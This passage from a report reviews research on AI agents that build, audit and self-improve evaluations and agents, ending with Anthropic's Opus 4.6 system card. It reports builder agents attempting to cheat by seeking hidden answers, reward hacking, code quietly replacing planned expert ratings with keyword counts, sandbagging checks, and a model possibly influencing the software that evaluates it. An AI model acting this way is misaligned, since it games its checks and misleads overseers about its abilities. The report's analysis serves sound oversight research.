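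The researchers first had Claude Code, an Anthropic coding assistant running the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, plan 40 evaluations and write the code for them. Only 12, or 30%, ran at the first attempt and returned a meaningful result. The researchers then built EvalAgent, which is the same assistant with step-by-step instructions for evaluation, templates, sample code and a service for looking up current software documentation. EvalAgent succeeded on 26 of 40 evaluations, or 65%.

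The paper's abstract reports a larger improvement, from 17.5% to 65%. The 17.5% comes from a model that had to write the whole evaluation in one reply without tools, so 30% is the fairer starting point. Another version of the assistant reached 60% without guidance. It saw only the agent's code, so it didn't have to read the logs. Zhou and colleagues think this figure is inflated because some of those evaluations ran on stand-in data rather than on anything the agent had done.

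Most of the improvement in first-run success seems to come from the documentation. When the researchers removed the lookup service but kept the rest of the guidance, success fell to 20%, below the unaided assistant's rate. Nine of EvalAgent's 14 failures came from one omission in how the code used a testing library, and the researchers estimate that a three-line fix would raise success to 87.5%. Getting an evaluation to run is therefore largely an ordinary programming problem, and better tools should solve much of it. An evaluation that runs may still not measure anything useful, and Zhou and colleagues describe three ways the unaided assistant went wrong in this respect.

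It measured too many things. For the generic requests, it wrote an average of 12 metrics per agent, compared with EvalAgent's one or two, and it favored measures that are easy to record, such as response time and the amount of text processed, over measures of whether the agent had done its job.

The assistant also wrote too much code. Its evaluations averaged 1,902 lines, compared with 289 for EvalAgent, and much of that code served no purpose. For 11 of the 20 agents, it wrote a report generator that the rest of the program never used. Asking for a plan first made this worse, because the assistant used the plan to add features. With Sonnet 4.5, a model judge preferred the evaluations written without a plan roughly three quarters of the time.

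The most serious problem was that the code often didn't do what the plan described. For a careers adviser, the assistant wrote a 1,031-line plan that called for experts to rate the advice from 1 to 5, but the code checked for certain keywords instead. For the trip planner, the code searched itineraries for 30 action verbs, so "the museum was closed" scored as well as a detailed plan for a visit. A check for the medical tool couldn't distinguish "The diagnosis is incorrect" from "The diagnosis is Type 2 Diabetes". Another, for the hotel finder, gave zero to any location outside San Francisco's financial district. Such keyword counts appeared in the evaluations of 15 of the 20 agents when the assistant planned first, compared with four when it used EvalAgent.

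A manager who read only the plan for the careers adviser would have approved an evaluation that nobody had built. Unlike the failure at the retailer, where version B overlooks gift cards, this one didn't come from a lack of knowledge, because the assistant had described a reasonable standard. It then replaced that standard with something easier to program, perhaps because a program can run a keyword count reliably but can't consult a panel of experts.

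EvalAgent mostly used a model judge with written criteria, so its evaluations are subject to the biases and shared errors of model judges. Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether the scores tracked the real quality of the 20 agents, and unlike EvalBuilder, their study had no trusted ranking to check against. EvalAgent's 65% measures only whether the evaluation ran and returned a non-empty result, so it can't be compared with a pairwise accuracy of 0.65.

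### How far to trust the comparison

Zhou and colleagues had no trusted answer to check the evaluations against, so they relied on their model judge, an agent running Claude Opus 4.5, to compare them in pairs. The human experts also compared 40 of these pairs, each with one evaluation from EvalAgent and one from the unaided assistant that planned first.

The judge agreed with the experts on 39 of the 40 winners, but it named EvalAgent the winner in about nine of every ten such comparisons, so a program that always answered "EvalAgent" would have matched the experts nearly as often. The judge's verdicts on separate points are more informative. It agreed with the experts on the relevance of the metrics in 39 of 40 cases, but on whether the code followed the plan in only 24, little better than its record on plan quality. Checking the code against the plan matters most for catching the keyword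 problem, and the judge was unreliable at it. When the researchers ran the judge three times on the same material, all three verdicts agreed in 76% of cases.

The scoring rules also favored EvalAgent. They treated brevity as a virtue and long plans and oversized code as warning signs, while EvalAgent's instructions called for 200 to 400 lines of code in two to four files. The human experts used the same rules, so their agreement with the judge doesn't remove the problem. A shorter evaluation may well be better because it is easier to maintain, but the study partly rewards EvalAgent for following a style that the researchers chose in advance, a weakness that the measure of first-run success doesn't share.

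El Filali and Bedar warn that judges favor answers from their own model family, but this is less of a concern here because Claude models wrote both evaluations in every pair. A general bias toward Claude's work wouldn't help one side more than the other, though it could still lead the judge to overlook faults that both evaluations had. The risk was more direct in EvalBuilder, where GLM-5.2 was a builder, a candidate and one of the judges that its own verifier used. GLM-5.2 found that its judge had given full marks to an answer that failed the automatic tests, and it added MiniMax-M3 as a second judge, but MiniMax-M3 was also a candidate. Neither study measured how much such judges favored themselves, so the size of the effect on these results is unknown.

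### Finding faults in tests people wrote

Agents look much more capable when asked to find faults in an existing test. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, an auditing system tried on two benchmarks for scientific agents. For each task, a model receives the instructions, the reference solution, the scoring program and the description of the computing environment, and looks for contradictions between them. It must cite the lines that support each finding, and report two findings as one if a single repair would fix both. People then decide which findings are real.

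The first benchmark, ScienceAgentBench, has 102 data-analysis tasks. Its makers had put it through several rounds of review with nine subject experts, but Tu and colleagues still found 12 defects, all of which the makers confirmed. In one task, the instructions told the agent to analyse ecg_1000hz.csv, but the reference solution used a different file. In another, the instructions asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation that represents molecules as strings of letters and symbols, but the scoring program searched for the drugs' ordinary names, so an agent that followed the instructions would have failed.

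People miss such contradictions because somebody who has written a solution knows which file it uses and tends to read the instructions as if they mentioned it. Tu and colleagues compare this to the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of imagining that others don't know what you know. A model reading all four parts at once has no memory of writing them.

The audit itself found the confirmed defects, so they show that BenchGuard finds real faults but not how many it misses. The second benchmark, a set of bioinformatics problems called BIXBench, provides an independent check because experts had separately reviewed 50 of its tasks and revised 17. Tu and colleagues divided these revisions into 24 distinct issues. Five models together identified 20 of the 24 (83.3%), and the best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified 13. Running all five models on the 50 tasks took less than 12 minutes and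 cost $14.38.

The five audits returned 383 findings, counting repeats between models, and 272 of them matched nothing on the experts' list. Most of these were generic warnings, requests for minor clarification or objections to defensible scientific choices. The researchers judged 24 to be serious, and these concerned five tasks. One scoring program removed the minus sign from an answer. One reference solution silently dropped two samples, an error that all five models flagged and the experts had missed. Nobody outside the project has confirmed the problems in these five tasks. Sorting the 272 findings took under an hour, which is worthwhile if it turns up even a few broken tasks.

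A model also judged which findings matched the experts' issues, and the result depended on which model was the judge. Gemini 3.0 Flash found exact matches for 20 of the 24 issues, GPT-5.4 for 19 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 17. All three were also auditors. In the main analysis, Gemini 3.0 Flash was the judge, and it found at least a partial match for 23 of the 24 issues in its own findings, more than in any other auditor's. This isn't good evidence of favoritism, because it had also reported the most findings and so had more chances to match. The researchers checked the exact matches behind the 83.3% by hand and found no mistakes.

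Repairing the defects changed scores only modestly. The ScienceAgentBench team released a corrected version after checking issues that BenchGuard had flagged. In the results that Tu and colleagues reproduce, which cover only small Qwen3 models, no score moved by more than two percentage points. Most rose because correct answers that the old version had rejected now passed, and one fell because the old grading had been too lenient.

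### Building from a written specification

An agent can also build test cases successfully after people have decided what to test, as happened at Microsoft. The company was moving online services from one platform to another, which could require changes to file paths, software libraries and deployment settings. Developers had moved 11 services by hand, which took 20 to 25 weeks each, and wanted to know how well AI agents could do the same work.

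In *Continuous Benchmark Generation for Evaluating Enterprise-scale LLM Agents*, Saxena, Maurya and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from services that developers had already migrated. An agent could be given a service's old code and tested against the new code, but the new code also included many features and bug fixes unrelated to the migration. To isolate the required changes, developers wrote short documents that each described one of them. The system then searched the code history for edits that matched each document and kept only those as correct answers. Some documents supplied the search keywords. Where a document gave only a description, such as "Windows drive names", a language model turned it into a search pattern. When requirements change, developers edit the documents and generate the benchmark again.

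The researchers tried this with 137 documents on four services and compared the results with benchmarks that developers had made by hand. Every edit in the generated benchmarks also appeared in the manual ones, a precision of 1.0. But the generated benchmarks included only 25% to 67% of the manual edits, depending on the service. Saxena and colleagues call this recall strong, which overstates it, since a generated benchmark can miss three quarters of the manual edits.

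The researchers also judged the generated benchmarks more reliable than the manual ones, because the developers' first version had included obsolete files that the researchers' system left out automatically. This judgment rests on their own inspection, and they don't say how much of the material missing from the generated benchmarks was obsolete. A benchmark with high precision and low recall is still useful for detecting failures, since an agent that fails on an edit in it has probably failed at something that matters. Passing the benchmark doesn't show that the agent has finished the move.

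The language model played a small part. Developers chose the requirements, the correct answers came from earlier human work, and the model wrote search patterns to connect the two. Saxena and colleagues describe the principle as separating "what to test" from "how to test".

### Why finding faults is easier than choosing tasks

An agent auditing an evaluation can compare the instructions with the scoring program and see that the instructions ask for SMILES while the program looks for drug names. A person can check for the contradiction in a minute and discard the finding if the agent is wrong. An agent building an evaluation has no such comparison to help it choose 50 tasks that will separate strong models from weak ones. In EvalBuilder, the agent had only seven known scores to guide it, and many bad tests fit seven scores. The person who receives such a test can't tell that it is bad by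 reading it.

The builders in EvalBuilder were often good at finding faults in their own work. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that every visible model got full marks on 42 of its first 50 tasks, and it rewrote many of those tasks. It also found mistakes in its own answer keys. DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly diagnosed its reliance on nine tasks but kept them because the feedback rewarded this. So agents can detect some weaknesses in a test without knowing how to fix them or having a reason to. A similar problem arises when agents change their own metrics while trying to improve.

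Zhou and colleagues give some support to this explanation. Their written guidance improved the judged quality of evaluations most when the request was generic. In the model judge's comparisons with the unaided assistant that planned first, EvalAgent scored 97.4% for generic requests, counting ties as half a win, and 79.5% for requests that named what to measure, which left the assistant less to decide. But the unaided assistant's evaluations succeeded on the first run at nearly the same rate for both kinds of request (30% and 32.5%), which fits the view that making an evaluation run is a separate skill from choosing what it should measure.

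The contrast between auditing benchmarks and building them is less certain than it looks from the headline numbers, because the studies used different models and different standards of success. BenchGuard gets credit for every real fault it finds and loses little for false alarms, while a proxy benchmark has to get the whole ranking right. Nobody has given the same agents both tasks under matching conditions. Some faults are also hard to catch in an audit. All five models missed an ambiguous use of "frequency ratio" in BIXBench, and Tu and colleagues report that most of the issues the models only partly matched involved conventions of the scientific field.

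Tu and colleagues propose auditing a benchmark while it is being built. An auditor might well have noticed that GPT-5.4's verifier gave every answer to the interval task the same score, because the instructions clearly didn't match the scoring program. The problem with the nine-task core would be harder to catch, because it lies in how the builder chose the tasks, and each task could be sound. BenchGuard's categories cover wrong solutions, faulty scoring, unclear instructions and broken environments, but not tests that consistently measure the wrong thing. If the retailer's agent decided to rank versions by how fast they close tickets, the instructions, reference answers and scoring program could all agree, and the audit would find nothing wrong.

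## Experiments in which agents design and improve agents

Suppose the engineer at the retailer gives version B of the customer-service agent its own source code, the logs of its past failures and a set of refund tasks, and asks it to write a better version C. Several research groups have run experiments like this, mostly with agents that write software. The agents improved a great deal when people supplied the test, and much of the gain carried over to other tasks. Agents did worse when they had to write another agent almost from scratch. There is less evidence about what happens when they can also change the test.

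### How the loop works

An agent proposes a change to its own code or another agent's. A program runs the changed version on a set of tasks, and a verifier scores the results. A rule then determines whether to keep the new version and which version to change next. The loop repeats until the time or money runs out.

In all the experiments of this kind below, the language model stays the same. The agent changes the harness around it, which includes the tools, instructions, memory and order of steps. For example, Version B might add a tool that looks up the gift card policy, or a step that confirms the amount before paying.

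In these experiments, the agent can change much of how it works, but people usually set the tasks, the verifier, the rule for keeping versions and the final test in advance. The agent therefore has almost no control over how its work is judged. But if the verifier has a flaw, the loop will probably lead to reward hacking sooner than an engineer trying a few versions by hand would.

### From proof to trial and error

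The idea of programs that improve themselves is older than today's language models. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* (2003) described a program that could rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite would be useful. It could even replace its utility function, the formula that defines success, if it first proved that the replacement was useful according to the existing formula. Under that rule, a program built to provide good customer service couldn't switch to closing tickets quickly just because that goal is easier to meet.

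Proofs of this kind are not feasible for agents built on language models. Even a change that seems sensible, such as adding a tool, may confuse the model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaced the proof with a coding test.

The experiment started with a simple agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked a parent from an archive of earlier versions. The parent read the logs of its own test results, proposed one new feature and wrote it into a copy of its code. The new version then attempted 10 coding tasks. If it could still edit code, it attempted 50 more, and the best versions attempted 200 in total.

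The archive kept every version that ran and could still edit code, including those with poor scores. The system favored parents with high scores and few children, but it could pick any version. Two ancestors of the best final agent scored below their own parents, and the search did worse when the researchers kept only the latest version. It also did worse when the original agent wrote all the changes, so the later versions seem to have been better at improving code as well as at solving the test.

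The best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it attempted, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a set of coding problems in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. Some changes were mundane, such as having the agent replace a few lines of a file instead of rewriting all of it. Others made the agent attempt a problem several times and use another model to pick the best attempt. The researchers had asked for a better coding agent, and the search produced one that included a model judge.

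Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that a version's coding score only weakly predicts how good it will be at improving itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on high-scoring versions also being good at self-improvement. The scores that it and another earlier system used to choose parents correlated at 0.27 to 0.44 with how well a version's descendants eventually did.

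Their own system scores each version by pooling its test results with those of all its descendants and dividing the successes by the attempts. Suppose version P solves 6 of 10 tasks and its descendants solve 5 of 20, while version Q solves 4 of 10 and its descendants solve 13 of 20. P did better on its own, but the system will usually build on Q, because Q and its descendants solved 17 of 30 tasks, while P and its descendants solved only 11 of 30. This measure correlated with later success at 0.63 and 0.78 on the two benchmarks.

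On SWE-bench Verified, the Huxley system scored 56.67%, while the two earlier systems scored 53.33% and 50%. These percentages match 34, 32 and 30 tasks out of 60, so Huxley may have led the runner-up by only two tasks, which could easily be luck. A transfer test gives stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues ran the search with the small model GPT-5 mini, then tested the resulting agent with GPT-5 on SWE-bench Lite, another selection of SWE-bench tasks. It matched the best human-built agents whose results the benchmark's organisers had checked.

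### Changing how the changes are made

The Darwin system still contained hand-written instructions, specific to coding, for how the agent should study its failures and propose an improvement. The agent couldn't edit them. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agent edit these instructions too. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, one that does the task and one that rewrites the whole program, including itself. The rewriting part started with a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code.

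The researchers tried hyperagents on coding and on three evaluation tasks: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and writing reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated four-legged robot's movements while it learns. In these three tasks the agents were building graders, and past conference decisions, expert grades and a physics simulator provided the outside evidence that version B lacks when it tests itself.

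On unseen papers, the share of correct predictions rose from 0% to 71%, compared with 63% for an existing human-built reviewer agent. The rise makes the improvement look larger than it was, because the first hyperagent scored zero for giving its answers in the wrong format. An agent that always answered "accept" in the right format would have scored around 50%, judging by one agent's notes, which imply that conferences had accepted about half of its practice papers.

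The robot test was more demanding. During the search, the agents wrote reward functions for walking forward. In the final test, they had to write one that raised the robot's body as high as possible, and nearly all made the robot jump rather than just stand tall. The score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, slightly above the 0.348 achieved by a standard reward function that directly rewards height.

Zhang and colleagues also rewrote the Darwin system's prompt by hand for these two jobs. That version scored 59% on papers and 0.348 on the robot, which was not statistically significantly different from the hyperagents' scores. The hyperagents saved the work of tailoring the prompt by hand, but they did not clearly perform better.

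Skill at improving agents seems to carry over from one job to another. The researchers took the half of an agent that does the rewriting, using versions that had developed on papers and robots, and had them improve a grader of mathematics solutions. After 50 rounds, the transferred versions had produced graders that agreed with experts on 63% of solutions, while the original version had made almost no progress. The advantage shrank in a longer trial where the rewriting half could keep changing. After 200 rounds, the transferred agents had reached 64% and agents that started fresh had reached 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experience on other jobs helped the agents improve early on, but it may not have let them reach a higher level.

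Some hyperagents also began to keep records without being told to. One wrote a program that logged each version's score and calculated whether the scores were rising. Notes from another run show that version 55 rejected too many papers and that version 66 accepted 94% of them, which cut its accuracy to 52%. The next change added explicit reasons for rejection. By keeping records, the agents built part of an evaluation system, but every score in those records came from a verifier they couldn't alter.

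In a side experiment, the agents could also change the rule for choosing parents. They started with random choice, and in every run they arrived at a version of a well-known method that balances proven options against little-tried ones. The average score across the paper and robot tasks was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the agents' rules and 0.532 with the researchers' rule. None of these differences was statistically significant, so there is no sign yet that agents write a better rule than people do.

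| Part of the loop | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | People fix it | People fix it |
| Tools, instructions and workflow | The agent changes them | The agent changes them |
| Procedure for proposing changes | People wrote the central prompt | The agent changes it |
| Choice of which version to build on | People fix the rule | People fix the rule, except in the side experiment |
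| Tasks and verifier | People fix them | People fix them |

### How much of the gain survives

These systems choose the best of many versions, so some of the winner's score is luck. If 80 agents each solved half of all tasks in the long run, the top score on a 200-task test would be about 59% by luck alone, assuming independent results. Luck of that size could account for a good part of a smaller gain, but not for the Darwin system's rise from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench.

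A better check is to run the winner on tasks that played no part in choosing it, or only a small part.

| Search | Score on the tasks used to choose | Score on a wider or different test |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot | 14.0% to 38.0% | 14.2% to 30.7% on all of Polyglot |
| Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot | 14.0% to 38.0% | 20.0% to 24.5% on SWE-bench |
| Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench | 20.0% to 50.0% | 14.2% to 28.9% on Polyglot |
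| Hyperagents on Polyglot | 14.0% to 34.0% | 8.4% to 26.7% on all of Polyglot |

Some of the gain survived in every row, though the amount varies widely. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the Darwin system kept about two thirds of its gain and the hyperagents kept about nine tenths. The gain after moving from Polyglot to SWE-bench was only 4.5 points. The improvements also persisted when the researchers replaced the language model. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%, so the improvements weren't just tricks that suited the older model.

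Gains were smaller where people had already built a good system. A search that began with an existing mathematics grader raised the grader's accuracy on the held-out test from 67% to 70%. On the full benchmark, which includes the problems used in the search, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.1%, but the average error fell only slightly, from 0.178 to 0.175.

The improved agents may be better designed, or they may simply do more work on each task. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, and a perfect checker picks the right answer whenever there is one, three attempts will solve the problem about 66% of the time. The retailer could get that kind of improvement by paying for three replies to every customer. The Darwin system's winning changes included this sort of repetition. A fair comparison would give the original agent as much computing as the improved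 one. Zhang and colleagues count progress in rounds and acknowledge that evolved hyperagents may make more model calls within each round. They leave a comparison with equal computing to future work.

### Writing an agent from scratch

Improving a working agent is easier than writing a new one, because the improvement loop can always return to a version that works. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the harder task of writing a new agent. It cites *Meta-Harness* (Lee and colleagues, 2026), which found that modern coding agents can optimise harnesses.

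In the challenge, a builder receives an objective, a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), a quota of calls to a given language model and a time limit of 12 or 24 hours. It has to write a program that uses the model to solve one of five kinds of problem: competition mathematics, graduate-level science, competitive programming, software repair or long command-line tasks. The builder can submit drafts to a scoring service, which runs them on practice problems and reports the results. The final score comes from a hidden set of problems.

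The finished program runs on Qwen3-8B or Claude Haiku 4.5, both weaker than most of the builders. A strong builder therefore has to design a procedure that gets good answers out of a weaker model, and its own mathematical ability isn't enough. This makes the experiment a cleaner test of design skill than most.

The researchers tried 39 combinations of builder and problem type, with three runs of each. Only five beat the average of the human-made baselines.

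| Builder | Problem type | Average of built agents | Human-made baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Competition mathematics | 78.3% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Competition mathematics | 74.4% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Competitive programming | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Command-line tasks | 39.3% | 32.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Command-line tasks | 34.5% | 32.6% |

Three of the five beat their baselines by less than two percentage points, and the baselines weren't equally strong. For software repair and command-line tasks, the researchers used established agents that engineers had built. For the other three task types, the baseline appears to be a minimal agent with standard prompts, which Lu and colleagues describe as a lower bound. If so, 18 of the 21 combinations in those task types did no better than a minimal agent after up to 12 hours of work.

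Results varied widely from run to run. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three agents for software repair, which scored 60.0%, 51.2% and 21.6%. In a third of the combinations, the standard deviation across runs was more than 10 percentage points, while no baseline had a standard deviation above 5.3 points. This comparison is biased against the builders, because the baseline runs repeat one finished agent and each builder run produces a new one. Three engineers working separately might also produce agents of very different quality, but the study didn't measure this.

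Some failures were ordinary engineering mistakes. Several programs scored zero because they had saved no partial answers when time ran out. The builders also rarely kept track of their time. Successful builders tended to work longer and leave more time between submissions, but the number of submissions was a poor predictor of success. Their programs were simple. In mathematics and science, the best ones asked the model the same question several times and took the majority answer. In software repair, they used a short loop with a few tools and a single reminder to check the requirements before finishing.

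An auditing agent read the logs of every run and flagged five for attempted cheating, such as trying to obtain hidden answers. The defences held, and none of the attempts raised a final score. To test the auditor, the researchers withheld the access that builders needed to call the given model. Seven of eight runs then broke the rules, and the auditor's verdict matched a human's in all eight. The seven violations were clear, so the test doesn't show how well the auditor catches subtle ones. The auditor ran on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the competing models, so it could share blind spots with some of the agents it checked.

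### Mostly familiar designs

An agent that performs well may have found a new method or reused a known one. In *When AI Designs AI*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish between the two on six machine-learning tasks, including recognising bird species in photographs, detecting emotions in text and forecasting the weather. They collected 327 published human results and the papers they came from.

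For each task, they divided the human methods into modules and listed the options people had used in each. In a made-up example, an image classifier might have one module for the basic network, one for how it crops the photograph and one for how it combines several predictions. The distance between two methods is the number of modules in which they differ, so two classifiers that differ only in how they combine predictions would be at distance 1. Models did most of the sorting, and human experts reviewed the categories and checked a sample of the results.

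Of the methods that agents produced, 45.3% had the same design as a published human method, and another 28.4% differed from one in a single module. Only 3.2% fit none of the human categories, and none of those ranked in the top quarter for its task. The agent whose methods differed most from human designs, a research system called MLEvolve, also had the worst average results. In weather forecasting, however, the best agent-made method differed from the closest human method in three modules and beat the best published result.

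Yang and colleagues treat this as evidence that agents mostly recombine existing ideas, which seems right. It is weaker evidence that agents are less original than people, because the paper doesn't report how far each human method was from earlier human methods. Many published papers also change one component of a known design, so agents that do the same may be doing ordinary research. The measure also deliberately ignores tuning and implementation details, where a lot of real improvement happens.

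The agents in five of the six systems could search the internet, but they looked for existing methods in only 2 of 60 configurations. When the researchers supplied papers and code, the agents opened 5.4% of them. Supplying these references improved the result in 20 of 36 comparisons and worsened it in 15. The similarity between the agents' work and human work therefore probably comes from what the models learned in training, not from copying papers during the experiment.

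Agents matched or beat the best published human result in 10 of 72 configurations, 8 of them on the emotion task. An agent could submit up to ten methods for evaluation, and only the best one counted. The largest lead over the human record on the emotion task was about 1.2 percentage points, so some of these wins may come from having several tries at the same test. In all ten configurations, the best method combined several predictions, much like the repeated attempts in the Darwin system and the majority votes in the Meta-Agent Challenge. Combining predictions reliably raises scores, but the technique is well known and usually takes more computing.

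### When the test changes too

Every loop described so far kept its test fixed. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, a group led from the University of Cambridge, report that searches with a fixed test eventually stall because the best versions all score about equally well on it. Their Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluator improve along with the agent. The risk is that agents will drift towards evaluators that are easy to satisfy. In EvalBuilder, a builder kept a test that rested on nine tasks because those tasks agreed with the known scores.

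The Red Queen system tries to prevent this by limiting when and how an evaluator can change. The search runs with the evaluator frozen until a checkpoint, when new evaluators produced by the search compete with the current one at judging a fixed, held-out set of examples with known answers. The evaluator with the highest cautious estimate of accuracy wins. For example, if the current evaluator got 78% of 1,000 examples right and a challenger got 80% of 100 right, the low ends of their standard 95% margins are about 75% and 72%, so the current evaluator stays.

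If a challenger wins, the system deletes every score the old evaluator gave and tests agents again under the new one. This step adds a lot of testing, but it is necessary because a new evaluator barely changed the ranking in a trial that kept the old scores. To limit the retesting, the system spaces the checkpoints further apart as the search goes on.

The largest gains came in writing research papers. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the papers from a writer developed alongside its evaluator, compared with 21.8% from a writer developed against a fixed evaluator at similar cost. One of the four reviewers was a product of the Red Queen system. Without that reviewer, the average acceptance rates are 42% and 26%, so its inclusion doesn't explain the gain.

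It is much less clear that the papers got better. The reviewers' acceptance rates for the same writer ranged from 2% to 81%, and the panel included no human readers. Iacob and colleagues found that AI reviewers accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. They used the loop to train a stricter reviewer by rewarding new evaluators for catching AI-written papers that the old one had accepted. The stricter reviewer roughly kept its accuracy on the fixed examples. But nobody has shown that papers accepted by more AI reviewers are more useful to scientists.

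Results on mathematical proofs were more modest. After a long search, the best Red Queen agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a hand-built system, but the hand-built system earned full marks more often (55.0% against 48.3%). On coding, where ordinary tests already existed, adding a learned reviewer produced a higher pass rate than earlier methods and used fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). The researchers call all of these results early.

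This system reaches step three on the scale of handing over control, because agents write the verifier while people set the aim through the fixed examples. Those examples also limit what the new evaluators can learn to assess. If the retailer's examples include no complaints about gift cards, an evaluator that doesn't assess the handling of gift cards can win at every checkpoint.

### Questions without a score

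Open-ended research often has no such set of examples, so the researcher has to decide what would count as a good answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished studies. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the unpublished studies rejected both of the agents' versions. Two cases are too few to show how often agents would fail, and those researchers may have preferred their own approach. Still, the result fits the other experiments, where writing code that runs was rarely the main obstacle.

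Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic reported a better outcome in August 2026. Their automated alignment researchers, agents that work on making AI models behave as intended, mitigated all ten of the failures they were assigned. The team attaches a caveat to its comparison of the agents with human scientists. The assignment may also explain part of the difference from the Kirgis study, because someone had already decided which failures were worth fixing, and this gave the agents something definite to reduce.

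## What AI companies report about their own use

AI companies use agents to build and repair the tests they run on their own new models. Outsiders know about this mainly because the companies have disclosed it. The plainest disclosure is a single paragraph in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. (A system card is the report a developer publishes on a model's tests and risks.)

### A model that helped repair its own tests

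Before Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its staff used the model extensively to debug the software that was evaluating it, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". The retailer's engineer would be doing the same if she asked version B to repair the verifier that would score it.

A company would use a strong coding model to debug its evaluation software because the software breaks often and the model can find the fault quickly. Unfixed faults can also produce wrong results, as faults in CORE-Bench did for an earlier Claude model.

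But each of these jobs can change the outcome. Debugging can alter which answers the verifier accepts. An analyst can decide that a low score came from a crashed run and exclude that run. Changes to the harness can affect what the model can do in the test. *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), a two-part review of the card by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes an example. In a test of making a small program run faster, Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental harness, more than twice its result with the standard one. Anthropic's threshold was a 300-fold speedup, which it equates with 40 hours of expert work, so the model passed only with the experimental harness.

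Repairs can also bias a score unintentionally. A team usually looks for a bug when a score seems too low. Suppose a verifier has ten faults, five that reject good answers and five that accept bad ones. If the team investigates only rejected answers, it will fix the first five faults and leave the others, and the score will end up too high even though every repair was correct. Human engineers repair selectively too, and a model that makes repairs quickly lets them make more of these one-sided repairs before a deadline.

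Anthropic describes a narrower danger, that a misaligned model (one pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) could influence the software that measures its capabilities. It adds that, as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". That warning also covers honest mistakes. The company says it is monitoring the risk and developing mitigations, but it doesn't describe the mitigations.

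This account is good evidence that the practice exists, because Anthropic had little to gain from inventing it. But the passage doesn't identify the tests involved or the changes the model made, so readers can't tell from it how the practice affected the results. To measure the effect, somebody would have to run the same tests with the software before and after the model's changes, and have people examine every difference.

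The card's list of corrections shows that some errors are not caught before publication. Within about a month of the release, Anthropic lowered three scores because a better detector had found cheating that the first one missed. One score was for a group of agents on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. The new detector flagged 11 answers that the agents had reached by unintended routes. Anthropic removed the leaks and reran those problems, and the agents still solved eight. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, and the other two corrections were no larger. This is mildly reassuring, but these faults were in individual answers that staff could inspect. A mistaken change to a scoring rule might affect every answer to a task without making any one of them look odd.

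### Two reasons for thinking the risk small

Anthropic concluded that the practice posed no significant risk with Opus 4.6. It reasoned that its current training methods are unlikely to produce models with "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", and it had found no evidence of such goals in this model.

The second reason is partly circular, because the search for evidence used evaluations of the same kind. If Opus 4.6 had interfered with the evaluation software, it could have affected the tests that found nothing wrong.

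A clean result is more reassuring the more often the assessment catches misaligned models. Suppose that one model in 50 trained this way has dangerous goals and that the assessment never raises a false alarm. If the assessment catches 90% of misaligned models, a clean result lowers the chance that this model is misaligned from 2% to about 0.2%. If it catches half, the chance falls to about 1%, and if it catches a tenth, only to 1.8%. A misaligned model with access to the evaluation software might lower the detection rate towards a tenth, and the published result would still look clean.

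The evaluation isn't entirely circular, because Anthropic's alignment assessment (its study of whether the model behaves as intended) also drew on the model's internal computations, its behavior in trial use and the work of outside testers. Some of the outside testing was limited, though. Mowshowitz notes that the UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with an early version. Apollo Research, another outside tester, couldn't reach a formal assessment in the time it had because it saw so many signs that the model had detected the testing.

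Anthropic used both a model and a human reviewer to check whether Opus 4.6 was sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly to hide an ability. Researchers drew 1,000 records at random from Opus 4.6's dangerous-capability tests, including tests of earlier versions, and had an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, score each one for sandbagging and for generally worrying behavior. A researcher then reviewed every record that scored above zero for sandbagging or at least 3 out of 10 for worrying behavior, and found no explicit sandbagging.

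This procedure corrects Sonnet's false alarms but not the cases it missed. If the researcher had also read 100 random records that Sonnet hadn't flagged and found no sandbagging, she could have been about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the unflagged records contained sandbagging a person would recognise. That still wouldn't cover the subtlest cases. Anthropic acknowledges that a model could easily evade this kind of check if it sandbagged without putting the intention into words.

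Anthropic also tested whether its judges favour Claude. It labelled transcripts as the work of Claude or of another model and found that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 showed only a small bias towards those labelled as Claude's. Mowshowitz objects that the test would fail if a judge could recognise Claude's writing without a label, and he is right that it measures only the effect of the label. The test also can't detect blind spots that the judge shares with the model it is judging.

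### What the critics said

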